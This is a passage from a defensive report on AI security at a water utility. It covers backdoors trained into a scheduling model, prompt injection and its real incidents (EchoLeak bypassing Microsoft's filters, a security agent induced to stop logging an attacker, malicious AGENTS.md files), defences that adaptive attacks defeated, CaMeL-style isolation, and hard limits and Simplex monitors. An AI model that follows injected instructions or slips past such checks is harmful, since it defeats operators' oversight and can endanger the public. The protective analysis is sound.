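| An intruder edits last year's readings before the retraining | Hashes calculated each night and stored outside the historian | The readings were false before the historian stored them |
| A library in the scheduling software turns out to be malicious | The bill of materials, after a public warning | The library does its damage before the warning |
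| A tampered update produces poor schedules every day | A trial alongside the old version | Staff dismiss the differences as improvements |
| An employee of the supplier trains a backdoor into the model | Possibly tests with unusual inputs | The tests do not include the trigger |

For the trial, the utility could run the new version for 30 days while operators keep using the old one's schedules. Engineers would investigate any night when the two schedules differed by more than, say, two hours of pumping. However, a trial in April would miss a backdoor triggered by a summer heatwave. Such a backdoor would activate without further action from the attacker, at a time when demand is highest and an empty reservoir does the most harm.

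The utility can therefore also test the model with invented inputs. Suppose the model reads ten values, such as the electricity price, the forecast temperature and the level of each reservoir. Trying 20 settings for each value while the others stay at normal levels takes 200 tests. Varying two values at a time takes 18,000 tests, and varying three at a time takes 960,000. A computer can run that many on a small model and check each schedule against the reservoir's water balance. A language model has too many possible inputs to cover this way.

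These tests would still miss a trigger that depends on four values at once, or on a price that falls between two of the 20 settings. The employee who planted the backdoor may also know which tests the utility runs. To reduce this risk, the utility could choose new settings at random each year and keep them secret from the supplier.

The utility could avoid the risk of poisoned training data by using a conventional optimisation program, which calculates a schedule from the electricity tariff, a demand forecast and pump capacity. Someone could still tamper with its code or inputs. If the learned model saves enough energy to justify the risk, the utility can keep the conventional program installed and use it whenever operators switch the model off.

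## Protecting language-model agents from hidden instructions

Even a language model that comes from an honest supplier and passes every test can follow an attacker's instructions if they appear in the text it reads. This is called prompt injection. At the example utility, it threatens the agent that reads maintenance tickets and can change set-points.

### Why a model confuses data with instructions

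A language model receives its input as one piece of text, called the prompt, which usually contains the operator's instructions followed by the material to work on, such as a ticket. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from everything that came before, and nothing in this process reliably separates instructions from material.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares prompt injection with the older SQL injection attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a badly written website passes them to its database, which runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the data apart so that the database never runs the data. Language models have no equivalent protection,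 and although developers can train a model to prioritise the operator's instructions or label the untrusted part of the prompt, both methods only make the model less likely to follow injected instructions.

In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and an applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the application. This is indirect prompt injection, because the applicant has no access to the recruiter's system. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the system. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check who sent each request, but a language model cannot reliably tell which parts of its prompt are requests.

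### From a planted sentence to a changed set-point

An attack on the utility's agent, with the permissions it had at first, would go through five steps.

1. The attacker files a ticket about a leaking valve. It includes a sentence, worded like a note from the control room, that asks for lower pressure on the hospital's main.
2. The agent's software fetches the new ticket. Other systems search a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, and fetch the attacker's text that way.
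3. The software puts the utility's instructions and the ticket into one prompt.
4. The model produces a request to use one of its tools, in this case the one that changes set-points.
5. The software carries out the request with the agent's permissions, and the SCADA server accepts it.

Every program in this chain has worked as designed, so there may be no error message. A false report of a leak can only make the agent do its usual job in the wrong place, but a hidden instruction might make it do anything its tools allow.

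An attacker doesn't need an account on the ticket system to plant instructions there, because staff might paste a customer's email into a ticket or attach a supplier's notice. ASD's ACSC warns that web searches can also bring in hostile text, and that tools can return instructions to the model that uses them.

The defences act at different steps. Filters are meant to remove the planted sentence before the model reads it, and training is meant to stop the model from following it. If both fail, careful design limits what can happen in the fifth step.

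### Steering a tool that only advises

An attacker can also steer an assistant that has no control over equipment. In a scenario from Thapa and colleagues, a grid operator's assistant recommends an unsafe switching action. The attacker only needs to compromise a source of reference documents, a channel that distributes them, or a model update, and never contacts the assistant or the control room. The bad advice might change the settings of protective equipment or assumptions about which generators will run, which could put more stress on neighbouring systems. Finding the cause could take longer because it may be unclear whether the supplier or the grid operator is responsible.

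An attacker who alters a document could insert a false fact instead of a hidden instruction. For example, if the attacker changes a power line's limit in a manual from 600 megawatts to 900, the assistant could recommend overloading the line. A filter that looks for commands would miss this change because it contains no command.

Thapa and colleagues therefore call for checks on where documents come from, rules for when the assistant must hand a decision to a person, and fallback procedures. The grid operator could also show the source of each recommendation and when it was last changed. Before anyone carries out a switching action, separate software that doesn't read the documents should calculate whether the lines can carry the load.

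### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is the best-documented vulnerability of this kind in a widely used product. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Security got past a series of safeguards with a single email.

Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections let through an email containing hidden instructions because it was worded like an ordinary request to its recipient. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. The hidden instructions made Copilot add a web address containing confidential data to its answer. Microsoft's software removed links from answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them.

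The address pointed to an image, which the employee's software tried to load automatically, so the employee didn't have to click anything. A further safeguard blocked images from unapproved websites, but the researchers got around it with an approved Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request.

Aim Security reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in early 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. There is no evidence that anyone used EchoLeak against a customer.

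The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. The request carrying the data out came from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring on the customer's own network might not have detected it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

Both products had access to private data, read untrusted text and could send information out. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta" and suggest never letting one agent have all three. At a utility, damage to the plant is a greater worry than stolen data, so an agent that reads untrusted text and can change set-points is already dangerous.

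### Attacks reported in 2026

Attackers now use prompt injection outside the laboratory, although most of the accounts come from companies that sell security products.

The case closest to a control room concerns a company that used AI agents to search its security logs for signs of an attack. Check Point's technical director for France described it in October 2026 in *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, an article on the French technology site Clubic. Web requests carry technical labels, some of which accept free text. He said attackers used these labels to hide instructions in the data the agent was inspecting. They told the agent to stop recording activity from their address for ten minutes, which it did, and later told it to return to normal in another hidden message. He did not name the company, so outsiders cannot check his account.

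Another attack used AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents take instructions from. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the security company Forever Security found a malicious one in the downloads folder on a customer's computer. It contained instructions to install malware and send out session tokens, which give access to accounts. Forever Security stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage and reproduced it on two widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Its researchers suspect that a compromised website put the file there. They do not expect a software fix, because the agents are supposed to follow such files. An engineer at a utility should therefore not start an agent in a folder that websites can write to.

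Tools for agents can carry hidden instructions too. The security company Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. It flagged some MCP servers, which are programs that connect agents to tools and data, as suspicious. Of these, 22% contained prompt injection or misleading tool descriptions, as did 26% of the flagged "skills", which are packages of instructions that an agent can load. None of the flagged skills ran malicious code on installation, so a scan for such code would miss them. These percentages cover only the suspicious components, so they are little help in estimating how common the problem is overall.

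Even a legitimate supplier may insert instructions, so a utility can't assume that text from an approved service is harmless. To combat abuse of its services, Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' own operating instructions. In December 2026 the company said it would stop, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

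Researchers also keep finding new weaknesses. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four teams that each broke AI agents in a different way within ten days in July. None of these reports describes an attack on an agent that controls physical equipment.

### Filters and training

After EchoLeak, Reddy and Gujral recommended better filters and marking external text so that the model would treat it as untrusted. A month later, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that such measures can achieve little against a determined attacker. The researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

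The original tests mainly used fixed lists of known attacks, or general-purpose attacks that nobody had adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, in which a program proposes a piece of text, observes how the system responds, scores the result and tries an improved version. The table shows how these attacks performed against some of the prompt-injection defences.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
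|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector flags suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate detector flags suspicious text | 71% |
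| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and looks for repeated tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

On a fixed list of attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% for the first two defences and 2% for MetaSecAlign. Many of the texts that fooled the detectors looked like routine office rules, such as a requirement that staff delete a temporary file after rescheduling a meeting. A detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of ordinary text.

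These attackers had plenty of computing power, and the program that attacked the detectors could see each detector's confidence score. An outsider filing tickets at the utility would lack these advantages. But the researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who defeated every defence they tried, even with limited information about the system. In a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants as a group succeeded every time.

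Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. The utility could use one to screen tickets, but shouldn't give the agent more authority as a result. David C warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether, and against lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can always reword the instruction.

The number of successful attacks used to train an agent, which suppliers may also cite, is a poor guide to its resistance, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). Researchers used two automated tools to attack a small model, then retrained a separate copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks. The copy trained on 7,132 attacks still failed in up to 47.5% of 40 difficult test cases, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on 4,282. The researchers think many of the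 attacks in the larger set were the same trick in different words.

Training can make attacks much harder, but a patient attacker may still get through. Researchers rewarded an attacking tool for finding new techniques and taught models to check whether each action served the user's request. Standard attacks on the retrained models succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who could revise their text about 250 times still succeeded in up to 10% of the difficult cases.

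### Designs that limit what an injection can do

Another approach assumes that the model will sometimes follow hidden instructions and designs the system to limit the damage when it does. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The paper describes six patterns that follow this principle, and the examples in the table apply them to the utility.

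| Pattern | How it works | Example | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | A contractor's message leads to "open a ticket" or "call the duty operator" | Trigger the wrong item on the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of steps before reading any untrusted text | "Read today's tickets, then email a summary to the shift leader" | Falsify the summary |
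| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | One copy per ticket answers yes or no to "Is this a leak?" | Get a false answer for that ticket |
| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never sees untrusted text, and another reads the text but has no tools | The second model extracts a pipe number, which the first can use but not see | Supply the wrong pipe number |
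| Code then execute | The model writes a program, and ordinary software runs it on the untrusted text | The program looks up a pressure for each reported leak | Supply false values to the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's text before the model writes its reply | A customer's question becomes a database search, and the model sees only the results | Influence the search |

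In every row, the attacker can still introduce errors into the system but can no longer choose freely among the agent's tools. An agent built this way is less flexible because it can't take on every task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they depend on current kinds of language models.

David C passes on a simpler rule: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, an agent that has just read a contractor's ticket should not be allowed to change the pressure on the hospital's main if the contractor isn't.

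### How CaMeL works

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a detailed version of the code-then-execute pattern, in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains CaMeL's parts. For example, an operator at the utility might ask a CaMeL agent to find the leaks reported in today's tickets and lower the pressure at those locations.

1. A planning model sees the operator's request but none of the tickets. It writes a short program: fetch the tickets, extract the pipe number and leak size from each, look up the right pressure, and request the change.
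2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and contains no language model, runs the program. Only the interpreter can use the tools.
3. When the program needs information from a ticket, the interpreter passes the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and must return its answer in a set form, such as a pipe number.
4. The interpreter stores the answer with tags that record where it came from and who may read it. It also keeps track of which later values depend on that answer.
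5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter runs a security policy, a small function that someone wrote in advance. The policy looks at the tool, the values and their tags, and either allows or refuses the request.

Suppose a ticket contains an instruction to change the chlorine dose. The quarantined model may follow that instruction, but it can only return a pipe number and a leak size. The planning model never reads the ticket, so the instruction cannot add a step to the program.

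An attacker might instead get the quarantined model to return the number of the hospital's main, and the program would then carry out its planned steps on the wrong pipe. Those steps protect against new actions but not against false values, so the tags and policies have to catch the wrong number. The tag shows that the number came from a contractor's ticket, and the policy can refuse any pipe outside that contractor's current job.

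Unlike a filter, the interpreter enforces the rules whatever the models produce. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves, for a simplified system of this kind, that changing data labeled as untrusted cannot affect any value the system accepts as trusted. The proof does not establish that the utility's labels and policies are right.

### What CaMeL costs and leaves open

CaMeL blocks attacks well in most tests, but it often fails to complete the user's task. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested it on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks when no attack was present. The paper's own competing system completed 59, and its developers had an interest in the comparison. In a smaller test, *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reported that CaMeL cut successful attacks from 17.5% to 2.5% and completed 27.5% of tasks. A filter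 called PromptArmor let through 7.5% of attacks, but the agent using it completed 90% of tasks.

Other researchers disagree about the size of this loss. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it as comparatively modest on AgentDojo, while *AgentDyn* (2026) found that agents using CaMeL completed none of its fully open-ended tasks. The loss probably depends largely on the kind of task. The planning model has to write the whole program before the data is read, which is hard when the next step depends on that data. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL also used 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text as an undefended agent on a typical task, which makes it slower and more expensive to run.

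An adapted version of a defence may not protect as well as the original. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and another control system, Progent, to agents that work through a computer's command line, and tested each with five models. In nine of the ten comparisons, the researchers could not distinguish the attack rate from that of an undefended agent. They limit this finding to their own adaptations, but a buyer should test the version on offer rather than rely on results for the original.

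Even a correct version has gaps:

- Some tasks can't work this way, because the untrusted text itself contains the steps to carry out, as *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out. An agent that follows a repair procedure in a supplier's notice is an example.
- CaMeL trusts the first request, a weakness that *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies. If an operator pastes a contractor's email into the request, the planning model will read it.
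- An attacker who can see refused requests may learn secrets from the values in them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) found that, in the design it analysed, showing only the name of the refused tool avoids this leak.
- Each policy looks at one use of a tool at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues note that CaMeL has no natural way to express a rule about the whole job, such as "close every ticket you open".

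Nikolaou and colleagues propose a system that checks the whole program before it starts. If a plan would isolate a computer without the required approval, CaMeL alone would block the action only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long investigation. The added check finds the missing approval first and returns the program to the planning model for correction. It may reject some safe plans because it uses a simplified model of how loops run.

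### How often attacks succeed now

Developers have begun to publish how often prompt injection succeeds in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The table shows figures for several models, mostly from Anthropic. The "IPI benchmark" is a test of indirect prompt injection by the security company Gray Swan.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Strong attacks from Gray Swan | 1 | 4.7% |
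| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, without safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| | Using a graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker, with safeguards | 1 | 2.09% |
| | IPI benchmark | 1 | 0.5% |
| | | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | IPI benchmark | 1 | 0.2% |
| | | 15 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | IPI benchmark | 15 | 16.5% |
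| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | IPI benchmark | 15 | 20.0% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those for Opus 4.6 and the coding test of Opus 4.8 come from the technology news site VentureBeat, and those for the IPI benchmark come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

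Only results from the same test are comparable. On the IPI benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts less than half as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8, and Opus 5 did about ten times better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 4.8 looks more vulnerable than Opus 4.6 when coding, but it may only have faced a stronger attacker. VentureBeat reports that 7.03% of attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in that test without the safeguards, so measures outside the model stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

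The setting and the number of attempts can matter more than the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one setting and failed more than half the time in another. With Opus 4.5, the attack success rate rose from about 1 in 20 with one attempt to nearly 2 in 3 with 100. Buyers should ask suppliers for the attack success rate on the kind of task the agent will do, measured over as many attempts as an attacker could realistically make. At the utility, someone who can file tickets all year could make far more than 15 attempts.

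Tests can also become outdated. *The Devil is in the Context* reports that a recent model resisted all the older attacks selected for the study, but 17.5% of the new attacks built for it succeeded when the model had no added defence. None of these tests used a utility's ticket system.

### Can developers remove the flaw?

David C argues that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as reliably as they can prevent SQL injection, so organisations should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. He says a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. He fears prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection, which caused a decade of break-ins before better defaults made it rare.

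In Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 agents that use a web browser, no attack succeeded across 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presents this as a possible solution for browsers, but also cites OpenAI's admission that developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

The two positions are compatible, because one is about guarantees and the other about success rates. Even if the 129 scenarios were a fair sample of all possible attacks, a true success rate of 2% could have produced no successes. Real attackers will also look for cases the sample left out, as Nasr and colleagues did with defences whose reported attack success rates were near zero. Still, a fall in the success rate from 5.5% to 2.0% matters to an organisation whose attackers get few attempts and can do little harm if they succeed.

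The utility can therefore decide action by action. A low attack success rate is good enough for sorting tickets by urgency, where staff can undo a mistake in time, but not for actions affecting the hospital's main, where staff can't undo one in time.

For pressure changes in residential streets, the utility can use CaMeL's central idea without most of its overhead. The job follows the same steps every time, so engineers can write the program themselves instead of using a planning model. As in the earlier design with separate programs for reading tickets and changing set-points, the model that reads the tickets cannot change anything itself. But here it returns only a pipe number and a leak size instead of proposing a pressure, and ordinary software looks up the pressure in a table the engineers wrote. If that software also checks the pipe against the contractor's current job and an operator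 approves each change, a hidden instruction can do little more than make the model exaggerate a leak or name another pipe from the same job.

The utility should also record every request that the check rejects. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their text before it works, so a ticket that names a pipe on the other side of town may be the first sign of an attempted attack.

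## Setting limits that the AI system cannot override

Permissions, sensor checks, supplier controls and careful agent design make a takeover less likely or less useful to an attacker, but each can fail. The backup is a hard limit, a restriction that equipment outside the AI system enforces and the AI system cannot change. With hard limits in place, an engineer can calculate the worst an attacker could do without knowing how the attacker got in.

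### Five kinds of limit

The table shows how the example utility could use each kind. Pressures are in bar.

| Kind of limit | Example | Harm it bounds | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range limit | The pressure in a district stays between 3 and 6 bar | How extreme a single setting can be | Hold the pressure at 3 bar during a fire |
| Rate-of-change limit | The pressure changes by at most 0.2 bar in 10 minutes | Sudden shocks, such as surges that burst pipes | Move slowly to the end of the range |
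| Limit on actions per hour | The agent makes at most four set-point changes an hour | How many places are affected before staff respond | Choose the four most harmful changes |
| Interlock, which blocks an action while some condition holds | A pump cannot start while its outlet valve is closed | Damage from a dangerous combination of actions | Find a combination nobody foresaw |
| Separate safety system | A second controller with its own sensor stops the dosing pump if chlorine gets too high | Severe harm after normal control has failed | Cause harm that the sensor does not measure |

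A rate-of-change limit also gives staff time to respond, which takes the control room about 30 minutes. With a limit of 0.2 bar every 10 minutes, an attacker needs 100 minutes to lower a district's pressure from 5 bar to 3.

Whether a limit works depends on small details, such as how it counts changes. If a system is allowed four changes an hour and the counter resets on the hour, an attacker can make four at 2:59 and four more at 3:00. Counting the changes made in the previous 60 minutes prevents this.

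The limit also has to be between the AI system and the machinery. The controller at the pumping station is a better place for it than the SCADA server, because every command passes through the controller, whether it comes from an operator, the agent or an intruder. An intruder who controls the server could remove a check placed there. CISA recommends setting safe operating bounds for OT devices and thresholds at which a plant returns to control without AI. The guidance is voluntary and lets the operator choose the values.

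### A simple controller that steps in

Fixed limits work badly where safety depends on the state of the process. For example, running every pump at full power is safe when a reservoir is half empty but not when it is nearly full. Runtime assurance deals with this by checking the process continuously while the AI system runs.

Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a high-performance controller without a safety guarantee, a safe controller that usually performs less well, and a monitor that decides which one is in control. Engineers first proposed the architecture for testing new controllers on safety-critical equipment. It suits systems that might be hijacked because it never relies on the high-performance controller behaving well. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026)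 notes that realistic learned systems still cannot be completely verified, so the aim is to restrict the learned controller's authority instead of proving it correct.

There is no general switching rule, and engineers have to design one for each system. Suppose the utility lets an AI system start and stop the pumps that fill a reservoir, which overflows at 6.0 metres. With the pumps at full power and demand at its lowest, the water rises by 0.5 metres an hour. The safe controller does nothing except stop the pumps. It needs 15 minutes, because it reads the level only every few minutes and the pumps have to slow down gradually to avoid a pressure surge. The monitor must therefore switch at or below:

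switching level = limit − fastest rise × time to act = 6.0 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 5.875 metres

If it waited until 5.95 metres, the water would keep rising towards 6.075 metres and overflow the reservoir, even if every component worked. If the level gauge can be wrong by 3 centimetres, the switch has to happen at 5.845 metres.

The calculation must use the fastest rise that an attacker could cause, which may be faster than any on record. The figure of 0.5 metres assumes that the pumps deliver 1,200 cubic metres an hour while customers use 700. If the hijacked system could also close the outlet valve, all 1,200 would stay in the reservoir and the level would rise by 1.2 metres an hour. The switch would then have to be at 5.7 metres.

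Keeping the reservoir from running low is harder, because the safe controller may not be able to stop the level falling. Suppose the utility wants to keep at least 2.0 metres of water for firefighting. With the pumps off during the morning peak, the level falls by 1.5 metres an hour, or 0.375 metres in the 15 minutes it takes to start them. Even at full power, the pumps deliver 300 cubic metres an hour less than customers use. If the peak lasts another three hours, the level drops by a further 0.9 metres. The safe controller therefore has to take over when the level reaches 3.275 metres.

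The AI system may then use the reservoir only between 3.275 and 5.875 metres, less than half its depth. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes this as a general drawback of Simplex, because the main controller may operate only in states from which engineers can prove the safe controller can recover. Their design, which they apply to mobile robots, chooses from several safe controllers and calculates the safe region for the current conditions. It stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

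The utility could also vary its rule by time of day. Late in the evening, when customers use at most 1,000 cubic metres an hour and the pumps can refill the reservoir overnight, the utility could delay the switch until 2.25 metres. But an attacker who could change the monitor's clock could then make the looser rule apply in the morning.

The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back to the AI system. If the system resumed at 5.87 metres, it could push the level back to the switching point in under a minute, and the pumps would keep stopping and starting. The utility might let it resume only below 5.5 metres. If nobody can explain why the switch happened, the utility might also require an operator's approval. Another approach, called a safety filter, corrects individual commands instead of replacing the controller. Jäger and colleagues point out that such filters must solve an optimisation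 problem while the process runs, and that they also introduce rapid back-and-forth control.

### Why the limiter needs its own sensor

Suppose the monitor takes the water level from the historian, and an attacker freezes that value at 5.0 metres while running the pumps at full power. The water is at 5.0 metres when the attack starts, passes 5.875 metres after an hour and 45 minutes, and overflows the reservoir 15 minutes later. The monitor's reading never changes, so the monitor never switches. The rule is correct, and a test with genuine readings would have found nothing wrong.

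Authenticating the readings would make this attack harder, but a limiter with its own sensor doesn't depend on them. A float switch would be enough at the reservoir. When the water reaches a set level, it lifts a float that moves an electrical contact. If the utility wires the switch directly to the circuit that stops the pumps, there is no network message for an attacker to falsify.

A second gauge of the same type would give weaker protection. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that duplicate components can share a design fault and fail together, and that using different algorithms or sensing methods makes this less likely. A float can also stick, so someone has to visit the reservoir from time to time and lift it by hand.

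### The TRITON attack on a safety system

Plants with dangerous processes often have a safety instrumented system, which shuts the process down when conditions become unsafe. According to CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), the controllers in these systems often have several main processors, check themselves for faults and fail in a predictable way. In 2017, attackers installed malware called TRITON on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia.

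*Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) reports that the attackers had been on the company's office network for at least a year before they reached the safety system through the plant's OT network. In Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric*, staff at Schneider Electric, which made the controllers, say such an attack requires access to the safety network, control of a workstation on it, and a controller set to "PROGRAM". The plant had not properly separated its safety network and had left the controllers open to reprogramming.

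US prosecutors allege that the malware was meant to let the plant run unsafely while appearing normal (Department of Justice, *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*). According to an analysis published by SANS, a security training organisation, anyone who only wanted to stop the plant had easier ways to do so through the ordinary control system. Controlling the safety system is more useful for preventing a safe shutdown when a second attack or an ordinary fault makes the process dangerous.

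The attack failed because of bugs in the malware. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) explains that several safety controllers detected an anomaly and the plant shut down automatically. Prosecutors count two such shutdowns. Jeffries and colleagues add that the specialists who supported the safety system did not at first recognise an attack, and the company brought in security experts only after repeated failures. The refinery was offline for several days, according to CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022). The safety controllers prevented a worse outcome by failing safely, but a more careful programmer might have avoided triggering that response.

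No AI system was involved, but an attacker could use the same approach against any limiter that shares a network, a password or a programming tool with the system it limits. The limiter at the example utility therefore needs to be separate from the AI system in three ways.

- It should run on its own hardware. If it is a program on the SCADA server, anyone who controls the server can stop it.
- It should have its own credentials, so that no account belonging to the AI system or its administrators can log in to it.
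- It should have its own engineering access. A utility can easily buy a separate controller and then program it from the same laptop as everything else, which gives an intruder on that laptop a way into both.

The FBI recommends an isolated safety network, engineering workstations that never connect to any other network, locked cabinets, and a one-way gateway for data that other systems need. It also recommends an alarm on operators' screens whenever a safety controller's key is in the "PROGRAM" position. CISA's analysis found that the key no longer protected a controller once TRITON was installed, because the controller then accepted the attackers' commands whatever the key's position.

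A small utility may not be able to afford a full safety instrumented system. Jeffries and colleagues recommend mechanical protection, such as pressure relief valves, and safety logic built from relays, which are electrically operated switches. A relief valve has no program for an attacker on the network to alter, but somebody has to drive to the site to change its setting.

### Automatic limits in financial markets

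Stock exchanges and brokers also use automatic limits, though they have no physical quantity, such as a water level, to base them on. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) sets out a US rule requiring brokers that send orders directly to an exchange to block any order that exceeds a preset credit or capital threshold or appears to be a mistake before it reaches the exchange. The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. The SEC also says that only authorised people may have access to the trading systems and that surveillance staff must receive reports of completed trades immediately.

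The rule was already in force in 2012, when Knight Capital's unconnected limit failed to stop its losses. FINRA, which supervises US brokers, has found other weaknesses during inspections. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes firms that relied on an outside vendor's limits without understanding how they worked, or let a trading venue set their financial thresholds. It also reports that some firms left certain types of order out of their price checks and others set unreasonable thresholds.

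A utility could repeat these mistakes by checking the agent's commands but not those from a maintenance script, setting a pressure range so wide that it never blocks anything, or letting the AI supplier configure the limiter. FINRA's findings don't show how often a well-built limit stops a harmful order.

Trading halts apply to a whole market instead of a single order. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close normally stops trading for 15 minutes. This happened on four days in March 2020, and the index did not fall by the 13% that would have triggered a second pause on any of those days. That is weak evidence in favour of halts, because nobody knows how prices would have moved without them.

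China had a much worse experience in January 2016, when it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Prices hit both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, when trading ended within half an hour of the opening. The regulator withdrew the scheme that evening. A common explanation is that investors rushed to sell before the next halt could stop them.

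A limiter at a plant can cause similar trouble, because an attacker who knows that the pumps stop at 5.875 metres can make them stop again and again. Stopping is also safe only where the process can wait, which is true of a market that closes for 15 minutes but not of an emergency control room.

### When the right action is outside the limits

Limits based on normal operation will sometimes block a correct action. Firefighters may need more than 6 bar, or operators may want to cut the pressure quickly after a main bursts. If staff cannot override the limits in such cases, they will be tempted to switch them off permanently.

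Brokers face the same problem when a customer has a good reason to exceed a threshold. FINRA points to firms that document why they adjusted a threshold and ensure that temporary changes revert. The utility could install a key in the control room that lifts the rate-of-change limit in one district for two hours, after which the limit returns automatically. The AI system should not be able to turn the key or extend the two hours.

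An attacker could still fake an emergency and persuade an operator to use the key. Limits that prevent severe physical damage, such as the float switch, should therefore have no remote override. This will occasionally delay a correct action while someone travels to the site, so the utility should set few such limits.

Better design can also reduce unnecessary interventions. *Synergistic Simplex* cites an earlier system, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes limited information to the main controller so that the safe one needs to step in less often. That information should flow only from the safe controller to the main one, because a hijacked main controller could use a return channel to influence the safe one.

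### Small permitted actions that add up

An attacker who knows the limits can stay within them. Suppose a dosing model may change the chlorine dose by up to 1% a day. If it lowers the dose by 1% every day for 30 days, the dose ends up 26% lower, even though each change is within the limit. The utility therefore also needs a limit measured from a fixed point, such as 5% above or below the dose engineers last approved.

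Harm can add up across places as well. Lowering the water pressure by half a bar in one district may be harmless, but doing it in ten could leave too little water for fire hydrants. FINRA's *Market Access Controls* describes two ways for brokers to handle this. They can set each limit low enough that the combined total is still reasonable, or they can add up the totals across accounts and systems before accepting an order.

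The utility could follow the second method and allow at most two districts to be below normal pressure at the same time. This requires one device that receives data from every district, and that device becomes a shared component and an attractive target. Each district's controller should keep its own range limit in case the shared device fails.

### Functions with no physical limit

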